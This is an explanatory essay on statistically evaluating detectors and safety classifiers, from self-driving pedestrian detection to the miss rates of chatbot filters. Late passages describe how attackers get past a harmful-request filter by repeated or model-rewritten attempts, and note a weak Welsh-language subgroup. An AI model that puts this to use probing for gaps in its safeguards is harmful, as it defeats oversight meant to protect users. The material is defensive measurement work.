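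At one junction, the two measures ranked the detectors PointPillars and SSN in opposite orders. PointPillars reported two nonexistent cars just in front of the test car, so its weighted F1 was 0.69, against 0.96 for SSN. But PointPillars did better on the planning measure, scoring 0.68 against 3.67, where lower is better. Deleting the nearest car from SSN's output improved its planning score to 3.31. Because the planning score can improve when a detector misses the closest car, it is a poor basis for a safety argument on its own.

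Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both measures indicate safety and that testers should use them together. Their results show only that adding errors near the car worsens both scores on average. No car drove using the detectors' output, so the study can't show which measure is right when they disagree.

### Do hazard weights assume too much about the planner?

Every hazard weight involves a guess about what the car will do next. The criticality model assumes the car will keep its current velocity. If the car is about to turn right, a pedestrian crossing the side street may get a low weight even though she will soon be in front of it. Planners also differ in which objects they respond to, which is why Schreier and colleagues list their use of a single planner as a limitation. A detector that scores well under one set of weights might therefore be a poor match for another company's car.

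Bansal and colleagues reply that their ranks depend on what vehicles can physically do, whatever planner they use. They in turn criticize measures that run a planner, because the results can reflect the planner's biases and fail to separate safety from progress along the route. Their own ranks also rest on assumptions. On ice, where a car might brake at only 2 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h would take about 7 s instead of 2, and the ranks would have to change. But engineers can measure and defend a braking rate, unlike the choice of R_max.

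Equal weights don't avoid the problem, since they imply that detecting a car parked on the far side of a junction matters as much to the planner as detecting the one it is following. Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend setting the maxima to suit the particular vehicle's requirements, so that the assumptions match its planner. That seems right for a company testing its own car. For a public benchmark, where nobody knows which planner will use the detector, separate recall figures for each risk rank are safer than a weighted total, because readers can see how many dangerous objects each detector missed and apply their own weights.

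## From a confusion matrix to the probability that a system meets a requirement

A hazard weight is a guess about how the car will respond to an error. Engineers who know how the car chooses its speed can calculate the response instead. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use a confusion matrix to calculate the probability that the whole car meets a stated requirement.

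In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells. On the pavement beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing, and whatever is there doesn't move. Speed is the number of cells the car covers in one time step, and it can change by at most 1 per step. At every step, the car's classifier reports what it sees on the pavement. The requirement has three parts:

- If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in cell 56.
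- If there isn't, it must not stop in cell 56.
- It must never stop before cell 56.

### Stating the requirement in temporal logic

A statement such as "the car is in cell 56" is true at some moments and false at others. Ordinary logic can combine such statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then", but it has no way to refer to earlier or later moments. Linear temporal logic adds operators that do:

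| Formula | Symbols | True if |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | ○p | p is true at the next step |
| Always p | □p | p is true now and at every later step |
| Eventually p | ◇p | p is true now or at some later step |
| p until q | p U q | q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it |

The car's requirement needs only "always":

□ (pedestrian and cell ≥ 56 → cell = 56 and speed = 0)

□ (no pedestrian → not (cell = 56 and speed = 0))

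□ not (cell ≤ 55 and speed = 0)

The top formula means that at every step, if there is a pedestrian and the car has reached or passed cell 56, then the car is stopped in cell 56. Each formula is either true or false of a complete drive, so software can check it without interpreting anything.

A formal requirement can still be the wrong one. The last formula, as printed in 2021, also covers cell 56, so it forbids the stop that the top formula requires, although the accompanying text is correct. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) corrects this error but rewrites the pedestrian formula so that it restricts the car only while the car is in cell 56. A car moving three cells per step could satisfy the rewritten formula while driving past the pedestrian from cell 54 to cell 57. The reported probabilities fall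 as speed rises, so the software probably used a stricter version.

### From readings to moves

Badithela and colleagues put the reference classes in the columns of the matrix and divide each count by its column total. Each column then sums to 1 and gives the probability of each reading for one true state of the pavement. They name no dataset for the matrix below, so the rates are presumably illustrative.

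| Reading | Pedestrian there | Object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian** | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| **Object** | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| **Nothing** | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The controller, the software that sets the speed, treats every reading as true. If it reads "object", it lowers the speed by 1 per step to 1, then holds it there. If it reads "nothing", it raises the speed by 1 per step until it reaches the maximum. If it reads "pedestrian", it follows a plan for stopping in cell 56. A program generated this plan from the three formulas, and the plan is guaranteed to work only if the readings are correct.

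### Building the Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move between them, where the probabilities depend only on the current state. Here a state is a position and a speed, so a car with a maximum speed of 10 has at most 65 × 11 = 715 of them. For each state, the algorithm goes through the three readings, looks up the controller's move, and adds the chance of that reading to the probability of that move. It builds a separate chain for each thing that might be on the pavement. With a pedestrian there, two of the states look like this:

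| Current state | Reading | Chance | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, speed 10 | Pedestrian or object | 12/15 | Cell 11, speed 9 |
| | Nothing | 3/15 | Cell 11, speed 10 |
| Cell 55, speed 1 | Pedestrian | 10/15 | Cell 56, speed 0 |
| | Object | 2/15 | Cell 56, speed 1 |
| | Nothing | 3/15 | Cell 56, speed 2 |

The probability of meeting the requirement from any state is the average of the probabilities from the possible next states, weighted by the chance of moving to each one. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates this for the whole chain. Badithela and colleagues used one called Storm and say that such tools have handled chains with billions of states.

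### The calculation by hand

A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 and slows down at every step covers 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 cells, which brings it to a stop in exactly cell 56. It has no distance to spare, so a single reading of "nothing" makes it overshoot. During the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both slow the car down. At the tenth step it is moving at speed 1, and only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability is therefore

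(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

The first preprint by Badithela and colleagues incorrectly gives this as 0.895, which would be a fairly good result. A later version has the correct figure.

A car whose classifier recognizes the pedestrian in 67% of readings thus stops for her 9% of the time. A car with a maximum speed of 1 stops 67% of the time, because only its last reading has to be correct. Both figures cover only the approach. If the pedestrian stays where she is, a later reading of "nothing" could set the car moving again, which the pedestrian formula also forbids.

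Recall alone doesn't determine the result. For the car that starts at speed 10, what matters is how the classifier divides its mistakes between "object" and "nothing":

| Read as pedestrian | Read as object | Read as nothing | Chance that the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/15 | 5/15 | 0 | 67% |
| 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 9% |
| 10/15 | 0 | 5/15 | 2% |

A cost matrix can also treat these mistakes differently, but someone has to choose the costs, whereas here the difference follows from the controller's rules.

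The example is harsh because the car starts at the last point from which it can still stop. If every mistake were a reading of "nothing", recall would have to be about 99.99% for this car to fail only once in 1,000 approaches. A car that began braking earlier could tolerate many more mistakes.

### Higher recall helps one requirement and hurts another

Badithela and colleagues also built matrices for different pairs of precision and recall and calculated the results for a car with a maximum speed of 5. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none. A car with a maximum speed of 1 shows the same thing and is easy to work out by hand. I.e., its last reading decides everything, so with two pairs chosen for illustration, their construction gives:

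| | Higher recall | Higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 70% | 90% |
| Car stops when there is a pedestrian | 90% | 70% |
| Car drives on when there isn't | 81% | 96% |

They conclude that maximizing recall is not always the best strategy for meeting formal requirements. This is true if every requirement counts equally, as it does in the logic. But hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping beside a bin, so a developer could accept these numbers and still prefer the higher recall. The calculation shows how much that choice increases needless stops.

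The paper's definition of precision leaves out prevalence:

precision = recall / (recall + false positive rate)

This formula is correct only if half of all cases are pedestrians. In the matrix above, the false positive rate for pedestrians is 2.5/15 if the other two classes are equally common, so the formula gives a precision of 80%. If 1 case in 100 were a pedestrian, the precision would be about 4%. The pairs in the comparison follow another rule, which is correct only if all three classes are equally common.

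The stopping probabilities don't depend on this mistake, because each chain assumes that the true state of the pavement is known. Prevalence matters when engineers combine the chains into one figure. Badithela and colleagues say this is possible if the mix of situations is known. For the car with a maximum speed of 1, suppose a pedestrian is present in 1% of cases, an object in 9% and nothing in 90%. The car then meets its requirement 80.5% of the time. If it never recognized a pedestrian, the figure would fall only to 79.8%, so the separate probabilities are much more useful than the total.

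### Errors that persist from one reading to the next

Multiplying 12/15 by itself nine times assumes that each reading is an independent draw from the column. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a detector misses someone in a dark coat at dusk, it will probably miss her in the next image too, because the two images are nearly identical. The confusion matrix can't show this dependence because it counts readings without regard to their order.

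At the opposite extreme, the classifier's initial reading persists for the whole approach. The car that starts at speed 10 then stops whenever that reading is "pedestrian", which has a probability of 10/15, or 0.67. This is more than seven times the probability calculated by assuming independence.

For a car that needs only one correct reading, the error goes the other way, and assuming independence understates the probability of failure. Suppose a car has ten readings and will stop if any one of them is "pedestrian", because it starts braking at once and ignores later readings. If errors are independent, it fails only if all ten readings are wrong, which has a probability of (5/15)¹⁰, or 1.7 in 100,000. If the first reading persists, it fails 1 time in 3, almost 20,000 times as often.

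Real detectors probably lie in between. In the table, each reading after the first has a fixed chance of repeating the previous one and is otherwise a fresh draw. The confusion matrix is the same in every row.

| Chance of repeating the previous reading | Car that must slow down at all ten steps: chance that it stops | Car that needs one correct reading in ten: chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
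| 0% | 9% | 0.0017% |
| 50% | 26% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 56% | 18% |
| 100% | 67% | 33% |

Engineers try to build cars with distance to spare and several chances to notice a hazard. Assuming that misses in different images are independent is therefore most misleading for the designs that look safest. A developer who multiplied the miss rates of ten images could report a failure rate thousands of times too low.

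To fix part of the problem, testers can use recorded drives to measure how often one miss follows another, and engineers can include the previous reading in each state of the Markov chain. With three classes, doing so only triples the number of states. This change wouldn't fully account for lasting causes of misses, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian until the car is very close. For those, testers need to count misses per pedestrian instead of per image.

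In 2023, Badithela and colleagues left the tracking of errors across images to future work. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a later thesis chapter based on both papers, does the same. According to the chapter, tracking should improve the results, because a car that has already recorded a pedestrian needn't change its plan when the detector misses her in one image. Tracking helps with scattered misses, but not with a pedestrian the detector has never found.

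### Matrices for different distances

The 2021 method uses one matrix for all distances, although most detectors find near objects more easily than distant ones. In 2023, Badithela and colleagues built a separate matrix for every 10 m of distance and used the matching one at each step of the chain.

The researchers took the rates from a real detector, YOLOv3, which they ran on front-camera images from 85 nuScenes scenes. Within 10 m, it found 31 of 152 pedestrians and 165 of 830 other objects, about 20% of each. The detector had been trained on a different dataset, and they wanted to demonstrate the method rather than find the best detector.

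With a maximum speed of 1, the car met its requirement only about 20% of the time. This fits the hand calculation, in which a car this slow depends on its last reading, presumably taken from within 10 m. At low speeds, splitting the matrix by distance roughly doubled the probability of meeting the requirement. A single matrix also includes distant pedestrians, whom the detector presumably found less often, so it understates how well the detector detects nearby ones.

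The matrices leave out detections that match no labelled object, on the grounds that unlabelled objects aren't relevant to the evaluation. The detector therefore has a false positive rate of zero on an empty pavement, whatever it reported, so the calculation can't show how often a car would brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

The thesis chapter does count these detections. It also uses a stronger detector, PointPillars, which works from lidar, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes. Its counts give these recalls:

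| Distance | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | No cases | 62% |

Distance has little effect on how well this detector detects pedestrians, but a large effect on how well it detects other objects. Whether splitting the matrix by distance is worthwhile depends on the sensor and on what the car has to detect.

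### Matrices labelled by what the controller needs to know

If five people are waiting at a crossing, the car has to stop whether it detects one of them or all five, but an ordinary confusion matrix would count four misses if the car detected only one. Badithela and colleagues therefore built a second kind of matrix, whose classes are the facts that the controller acts on: there is a pedestrian, another object, both, or neither. Testers add one count per image and distance range instead of one per object.

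Within 10 m, YOLOv3 reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained one (27%), while it detected 20% of individual pedestrians. The higher rate raised the car's probability of meeting the requirement. If the controller treated cyclists differently from parked cars, the matrix would need a separate label for each.

The 2023 paper describes both new matrices as "less conservative", meaning they give higher probabilities. Higher probabilities aren't necessarily more accurate. To check their accuracy, the researchers would have to compare them with how often a car using the detector really stopped, and they list hardware tests as future work.

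The thesis chapter shows how the new labels can make a detector look too good. Lidar scans in all directions, so a detector that finds one person behind the car is right that "there is a pedestrian within 10 m", even if it missed the person in front. The chapter therefore divides each ring around the car into patches about 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a car, and labels each patch by whether it contains a pedestrian. Within 10 m, where pedestrians were the only objects, the detector got the label right for 72% of whole rings but only 65% of patches.

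The probabilities calculated from patches lie between those from whole rings and those from individual objects. All are far below the levels of 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that, according to the chapter, are often expected in safety-critical applications. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 once the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians. But a value that looks close to 1 on a graph could still mean one failure in a hundred, and these results also depend on the assumption that errors are independent.

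### Working backwards to a pass mark for the detector

Engineers can also run the same calculation in reverse, by deciding how reliably the car must stop and then deriving the recall that the detector needs. This is one way to set the detector's pass mark, which they can't get from testing the detector.

The thesis chapter works through a case in which the car starts between 1 and 10 units from the crossing. The required probability of stopping for a pedestrian is 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance, so the requirement is strictest close to the crossing. To link this to recall, the researchers generated many matrices, calculated the stopping probability for each, and drew the highest straight line that stayed below all the results:

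probability of stopping ≥ 1.58 × recall − 0.622

The line applies only if recall is at least 60%. Solving for recall gives the detector's pass mark:

| Distance from the crossing | Required probability of stopping | Required recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 9 | 10% | 60% |

A team that develops detectors could test against these figures without knowing anything about the controller. The targets are much too low for a real car, and the straight line can't be used for much higher ones. Even with a recall of 100%, it guarantees a stopping probability of only 95.8%, so a target of 99% would require a recall above 100%. A curve that followed the results more closely could solve this. The line is also based on a sample of matrices, and a matrix outside that sample might fall below it.

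### When the rates are uncertain

The method treats every entry in the matrix as exact, although testers estimate each one from a limited number of cases. Small errors grow because the calculation uses the same rate at every step. If the chance of reading "pedestrian" or "object" were 0.75 instead of 0.80, the car that starts at speed 10 would stop 5% of the time instead of 9%.

Before 2021, Johnson and Kress-Gazit used Markov chains to study robots with faulty sensors, but they assumed that the error rates were known. According to Badithela and colleagues, Păsăreanu and colleagues extended the confusion-matrix approach in 2023 by adding confidence intervals to the rates, and applied it to a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. Engineers can use these intervals to calculate a range for the probability that a system meets its requirement. The intervals account for the uncertainty caused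 by small test sets, but not for errors that persist from one image to the next, which change this probability even if every rate is correct.

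## How much a test result can prove

The filter in the 10,000-request example had a recall of 90%, but only 100 of those requests were harmful. With a different 100 harmful requests, the same filter might have caught 86 or 94. A measured rate is an estimate of the rate over all cases of the same kind, and testers can calculate how far off it could plausibly be.

### The interval around a measured rate

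Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. For a rate p measured on n cases, the ends of the Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If testers repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Harmful requests caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
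| 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

When 90 of 100 harmful requests are caught, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 17.4%. The 9,900 harmless requests in the test make the 2% false positive rate fairly precise, with an interval from 1.7% to 2.3%, but they don't narrow the range for the miss rate.

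Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which fails for scores at or near 100%. For a filter that catches all 100 requests, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the test had proved the filter perfect. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 96.3% to 100%.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* gives the example of a network that recognizes construction signs for a motorway autopilot. The network found 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98%. To be on the safe side, the institute recommends using the lower end of the interval around this estimate, about 96%, which nearly doubles the miss rate from about 2% to about 4%. It then lowers the estimate to 95% to account for how well calibrated the network's scores are. This second reduction is harder to justify, since it comes from the institute's own framework for combining evidence and applies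 even though the institute calls the calibration very good.

### What a test without misses shows

Safety engineers usually hope to see no misses at all. If a detector's true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance that it finds all n pedestrians in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. The miss rate at which this chance falls to 5% is the upper limit that the test supports with 95% confidence:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

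m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 pedestrians without a miss, testers can claim a miss rate below about 3%. Solving for n gives the number of cases they need:

| Miss rate to show | Cases needed, all without a miss |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Below 0.001% | 299,572 |

The 95% isn't the probability that a detector that passed is good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the detector was, before the test, to be good enough.

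Many good detectors will fail a test that allows no misses in 2,995 cases. One that misses 1 in 2,000 pedestrians, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, a detector would have to miss no more than about 1 in 58,000.

Testers can make the test less harsh by allowing one miss in about 4,740 cases, which gives the same confidence. But they have to choose this rule before testing starts. If they plan for 2,995 cases and extend the test to 4,740 only after seeing one miss, a detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

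### From a miss rate to failures per hour

Requirements for a whole system often limit failures per hour rather than misses per case. If every missed hazard causes a failure, then

failures per hour = hazards per hour × miss rate

If a car meets a hazard once in 100 hours and misses 1% of them, it fails once in 10,000 hours. To fail only once in 10 million hours, it must miss no more than 1 hazard in 100,000. Showing this takes about 300,000 hazards without a miss.

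At one hazard per 100 hours, the car would have to drive 30 million hours to meet 300,000 hazards. Applying the zero-failure formula directly to a limit of one failure in 10 million hours gives the same figure. Splitting the failure rate into a hazard rate and a miss rate therefore saves driving only if testers can find or stage hazards faster than they occur on the road.

The miss rate in this formula is the share of hazards missed, which can't be calculated from some logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an illustrative log of a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. The log contains 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If only 200 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 1 hazard in 100, a far higher rate than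 two misses in 50,000 decisions suggests.

### How far a self-driving car must be driven

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three, a car needs about 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it's no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

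The 275 million miles assume that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for tests in which some failures occur:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for fatalities | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's actual rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
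| A rate lower than that of human drivers, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 65 million |

The middle row follows from the (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 failures that testers have to observe to estimate a rate to within 20%. Driving the distance in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a car only 5% better than human drivers, that distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show before a car's release that it is safe enough, at least for deaths and injuries.

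The zero-failure formula also appears in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but its design isn't good enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) derives the standard's minimum test distance as −ln(α) / A, where A is the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that exceeds it. The paper adds that the test must cover the relevant hazardous scenarios well enough, for example through the choice of route. A long enough test on an empty motorway would satisfy the formula but provide little evidence of how the system behaves around pedestrians.

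In December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones objected on a system safety mailing list that Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars was far too small. By his calculation, 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years rather than 400. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place. A fleet of 100,000 cars can show that a model was safe only after the public has borne the risk.

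Strigini's answer is convincing for the decision to release a car. For cars already on the road, Jones's larger fleet is more relevant, though few cars will keep the same software for 14 years. Strigini agrees that the assumption of an unchanged car in unchanged conditions is "normally wrong". He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even in this ideal case is clearly too optimistic.

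### Redundancy, simulation and prior evidence

Developers have three main ways to avoid such long tests, and each depends on an assumption that the tests themselves do not establish.

Using two redundant systems can reduce the number of test cases needed. A car might have one detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and another that misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only 1 time in 100,000. Testers could check the two rates separately with 2,995 and 299 cases, instead of checking the combined rate with 300,000.

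But if a tenth of the people the better detector misses are hidden behind vans, where the other can't see them either, the two together miss at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the intended rate. Testing for independence removes the saving. To show that the weaker detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the better one missed, testers need 299 such people, and at 1 miss in 1,000, finding them takes about 300,000 pedestrians. The case for independence has to come mostly from the design, such as using sensors that work on different physical principles.

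Testers can simulate 300,000 hazards instead of waiting 30 million hours for them to occur. The results apply to real pedestrians only if the detector misses simulated ones equally often. If glare from a low sun makes a detector miss 1 real pedestrian in 10,000 and the simulator doesn't reproduce glare, testing on a million simulated pedestrians won't reveal the problem.

Testers can also concentrate on risky scenarios, in a simulator or on a test track. To convert the results into failures per hour, they need to know how often each scenario occurs in real driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses statistical models to compare this approach with ordinary test driving and finds that neither is always better.

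Developers often have **prior evidence** that a car is safe before it goes on the road, such as a simple emergency-stop system that they have verified to be correct. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much such evidence helps testers. In their example, assessors are 90% confident before road testing that the car causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. They aim to become 95% confident that it is no worse than human drivers.

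A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so raising confidence from 90% to 95% requires a test result that multiplies the odds by about 2.1. Zhao and colleagues assume the worst case that fits the assessors' beliefs, in which a car that misses its goal is only just worse than human drivers and therefore hard to detect. Such a car would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, while one that met the goal would almost certainly do so. This result therefore multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.47, or about 2.1.

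That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, although the two figures use "95% confidence" in different senses. Kalra and Paddock's limits how often a bad car would pass, while Zhao and colleagues' is how confident assessors should be afterwards. If the assessors start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million miles. The advantage also disappears once deaths occur. With 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that takes 5 billion with conventional statistics.

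The conclusion now depends on whether the 90% is justified, and no road test can show that. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. There is little such history for neural networks that drive cars.

Salako and Muhammad found that this method can also mislead assessors if a log records failures without their type. After one failure of unknown type, enough further successes restore the assessors' confidence. But if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, and the assessors have no evidence that good monitors ever raise false alarms, they have to consider the possibility that only a bad monitor would raise one. In this worst case, no number of later successes restores their confidence. Equally cautious assessors therefore reach a more optimistic conclusion from the less detailed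 log.

### Intrusion detectors measured against a safety requirement

In *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022) examined whether existing classifiers could meet a requirement derived from a safety analysis. Their example is a detector for attacks on a car's internal network, through which a hacker could operate the brakes or the steering. They derived an acceptable risk of 1% from the car's hazards and applied it as a limit on misses as a share of all predictions. They then tested 12 classifiers on each of 9 public datasets of network attacks, for 108 combinations.

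The method finds the range of classifier scores in which the missed attacks lie and treats every "no attack" verdict in that range as unusable, so the car has to rely on another safeguard there. It widens the range until the misses outside it make up less than 1% of all predictions. All other verdicts, including every alarm, count as "sufficiently safe".

In 43 of the 108 combinations, more than 90% of the predictions were sufficiently safe. Gharib and colleagues conclude that these classifiers could potentially be used in their example system.

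They also show that two classifiers with the same confusion matrix can differ in how much of their output is usable. In their example, each classifier judges 76 cases and misses three attacks. One classifier gives all three misses a score of 7. If the car ignores that classifier's "no attack" verdicts with a score of 7, it loses four verdicts and can use the other 72. The other classifier's misses have scores of 7, 8 and 9, and so do all its correct "no attack" verdicts, so the car can't trust any of its "no attack" verdicts.

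The same effect appeared in the real data. On one dataset, misses made up only 2% of a classifier's predictions but were so scattered that 49% of its output was unusable. On another dataset, a different classifier's misses made up 6.6% of its predictions but were concentrated enough that over 90% of its output counted as sufficiently safe. Accuracy was a poor guide to performance on the new measure. Of the 43 combinations that did well on it, only 6 were among the 43 most accurate, while 36 were among the 43 with the highest recall.

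The requirement is weaker than it sounds because it limits misses as a share of all predictions. In one dataset, attacks make up 3.3% of cases, so a classifier could miss 30% of them and stay within the limit. A classifier that raises an alarm every time also gets a perfect score on this measure, and one of the 108 combinations did that. None of the datasets came from a car, so the 43 successes show at most that the approach is worth trying on car data.

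### The same counting for distances

Testers can apply the zero-failure bound to distances by counting every error above a limit as a failure. To show that a warehouse robot is off by more than 0.5 m in at most 1 in 1,000 cases, they need 2,995 independent cases in which it stays within 0.5 m. The bound holds for any distribution of errors. But positions recorded a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same case, so the 3,000 positions from five minutes of driving don't count as 3,000 independent cases.

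Testers can even choose the limit after the test, provided they use the largest error they found. If the largest of 2,995 errors is 0.42 m, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of all errors are no larger than 0.42 m. The result doesn't limit how large the remaining errors are, and they could be 10 m.

A limit that separates right answers from wrong ones needs more care. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) measured how far a classifier's output probabilities were from the average output for correct answers in the same class. For each class, they set the limit at the smallest distance of any wrong answer. The system accepts answers closer than this and refers the rest to a person. Sikar and colleagues expect every accepted answer to be correct.

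Accepted answers are 100% accurate on the data used to set the limit, because the method excludes every error in those data. On new data, an error may lie closer to the reference value than all the earlier ones. If a class had ten independent errors when testers set the limit, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of being the closest, in which case the system would accept it. One of the study's classifiers, which sorts photographs into ten classes, got about 96 of 10,000 test images wrong, or roughly ten per class. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, testers would have to fix the limit and then check 2,995 newly accepted answers without finding an error.

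### When conditions change

The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Finding all 2,995 pedestrians in a summer test doesn't show that a detector will find pedestrians in snow. If 1% of future pedestrians are of a kind that the test never included, and the detector misses them all, its overall miss rate could be 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

Testers can reuse some evidence from earlier conditions if they have reason to think the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Hazardous scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessors are 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. They are also 80% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in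 each season. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones.

More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the remaining 10% of doubt about whether summer is no worse. For a car that moves from summer to winter, the assessors couldn't argue that the new season is no worse, and they might have to start again.

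Zhao and colleagues found that a little doubt about a new city can add many miles of testing. After 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, assessors who are certain that the next city is no more dangerous need no further testing there. If they are 99% confident, they need another 19 million miles, and at 80% they need 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the original 69 million because the assessors had strong evidence about the car's safety in the original city, but for the new one they have only their comparison of the two cities.

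### Averages that hide a weak subgroup

A test set can include every condition and still give a misleading average. Suppose testers try a chatbot filter on harmful requests in two languages:

| Language | Harmful requests | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 940 | 893 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| Welsh | 60 | 27 | 45% | 33% to 58% |
| **Both** | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | 90% to 94% |

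The overall interval is narrow and correct for this mix of languages, but the recall for each language falls outside it. A harmful request in Welsh has a better than even chance of getting past the filter.

The zero-failure bound can hide a weak subgroup in the same way. If 150 of the 2,995 pedestrians in a perfect test appeared at night, testers can claim a miss rate below 0.1% overall but only below 2% at night. To show a miss rate below 0.1% in each of ten separate conditions, they need about 30,000 cases. They also have to think of the conditions in advance, and a detector might do badly on a group nobody thought to count, such as people carrying umbrellas.

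### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A chatbot's filter, unlike a car's pedestrian detector, faces people who deliberately look for gaps in it to get harmful answers. The number of attempts they need follows from the same formula as the zero-failure bound. If a filter misses 0.1% of harmful requests and an attacker tries independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 2,995. An attacker can automate these attempts. Proving a miss rate below 0.1% therefore shows only that the search will probably take about a thousand tries or more.

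Most attackers do better than random guessing because they learn from refusals and share what works. Once one of them finds a wording that gets past the filter, the filter may miss it every time. Kramár and colleagues' probe, for example, missed far more attacks after a language model rewrote them to avoid detection.

Developers therefore hire people to attack the filter and measure how much effort it takes to get past it. The result still depends on the attackers' skill and time. If 20 testers fail to find a gap in a month, a larger or more skilled group might find one the next day. The zero-failure bound can't rule this out, because the next attacker isn't a random draw from the same group. Limits on repeated attempts, such as suspending accounts after several flagged requests, can help more than a slightly lower miss rate.

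### Using a test set more than once

If a team tests many versions of a detector, one may pass by luck. A version that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 pedestrians has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. If a team tests 20 such versions and their misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Similar versions tend to miss the same people, so the real chance is usually lower.

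If the team decides in advance to test 20 versions, it can bring the chance that any of them passes by luck back down to 5% by testing each on about 6,000 cases instead of 2,995. This correction is practical because the number of cases needed grows much more slowly than the number of versions.

The bound doesn't hold if developers adjust the next version of the detector to fix the misses, because they are then tuning on the test set. After enough rounds, the detector will have no misses left on that set, and the bound will be meaningless. The safest approach is to keep a set of cases that the developers never see and use it once, on the final version.

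### Systems that recognize a test

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had designed the software in its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and fully apply the exhaust controls only during those tests.

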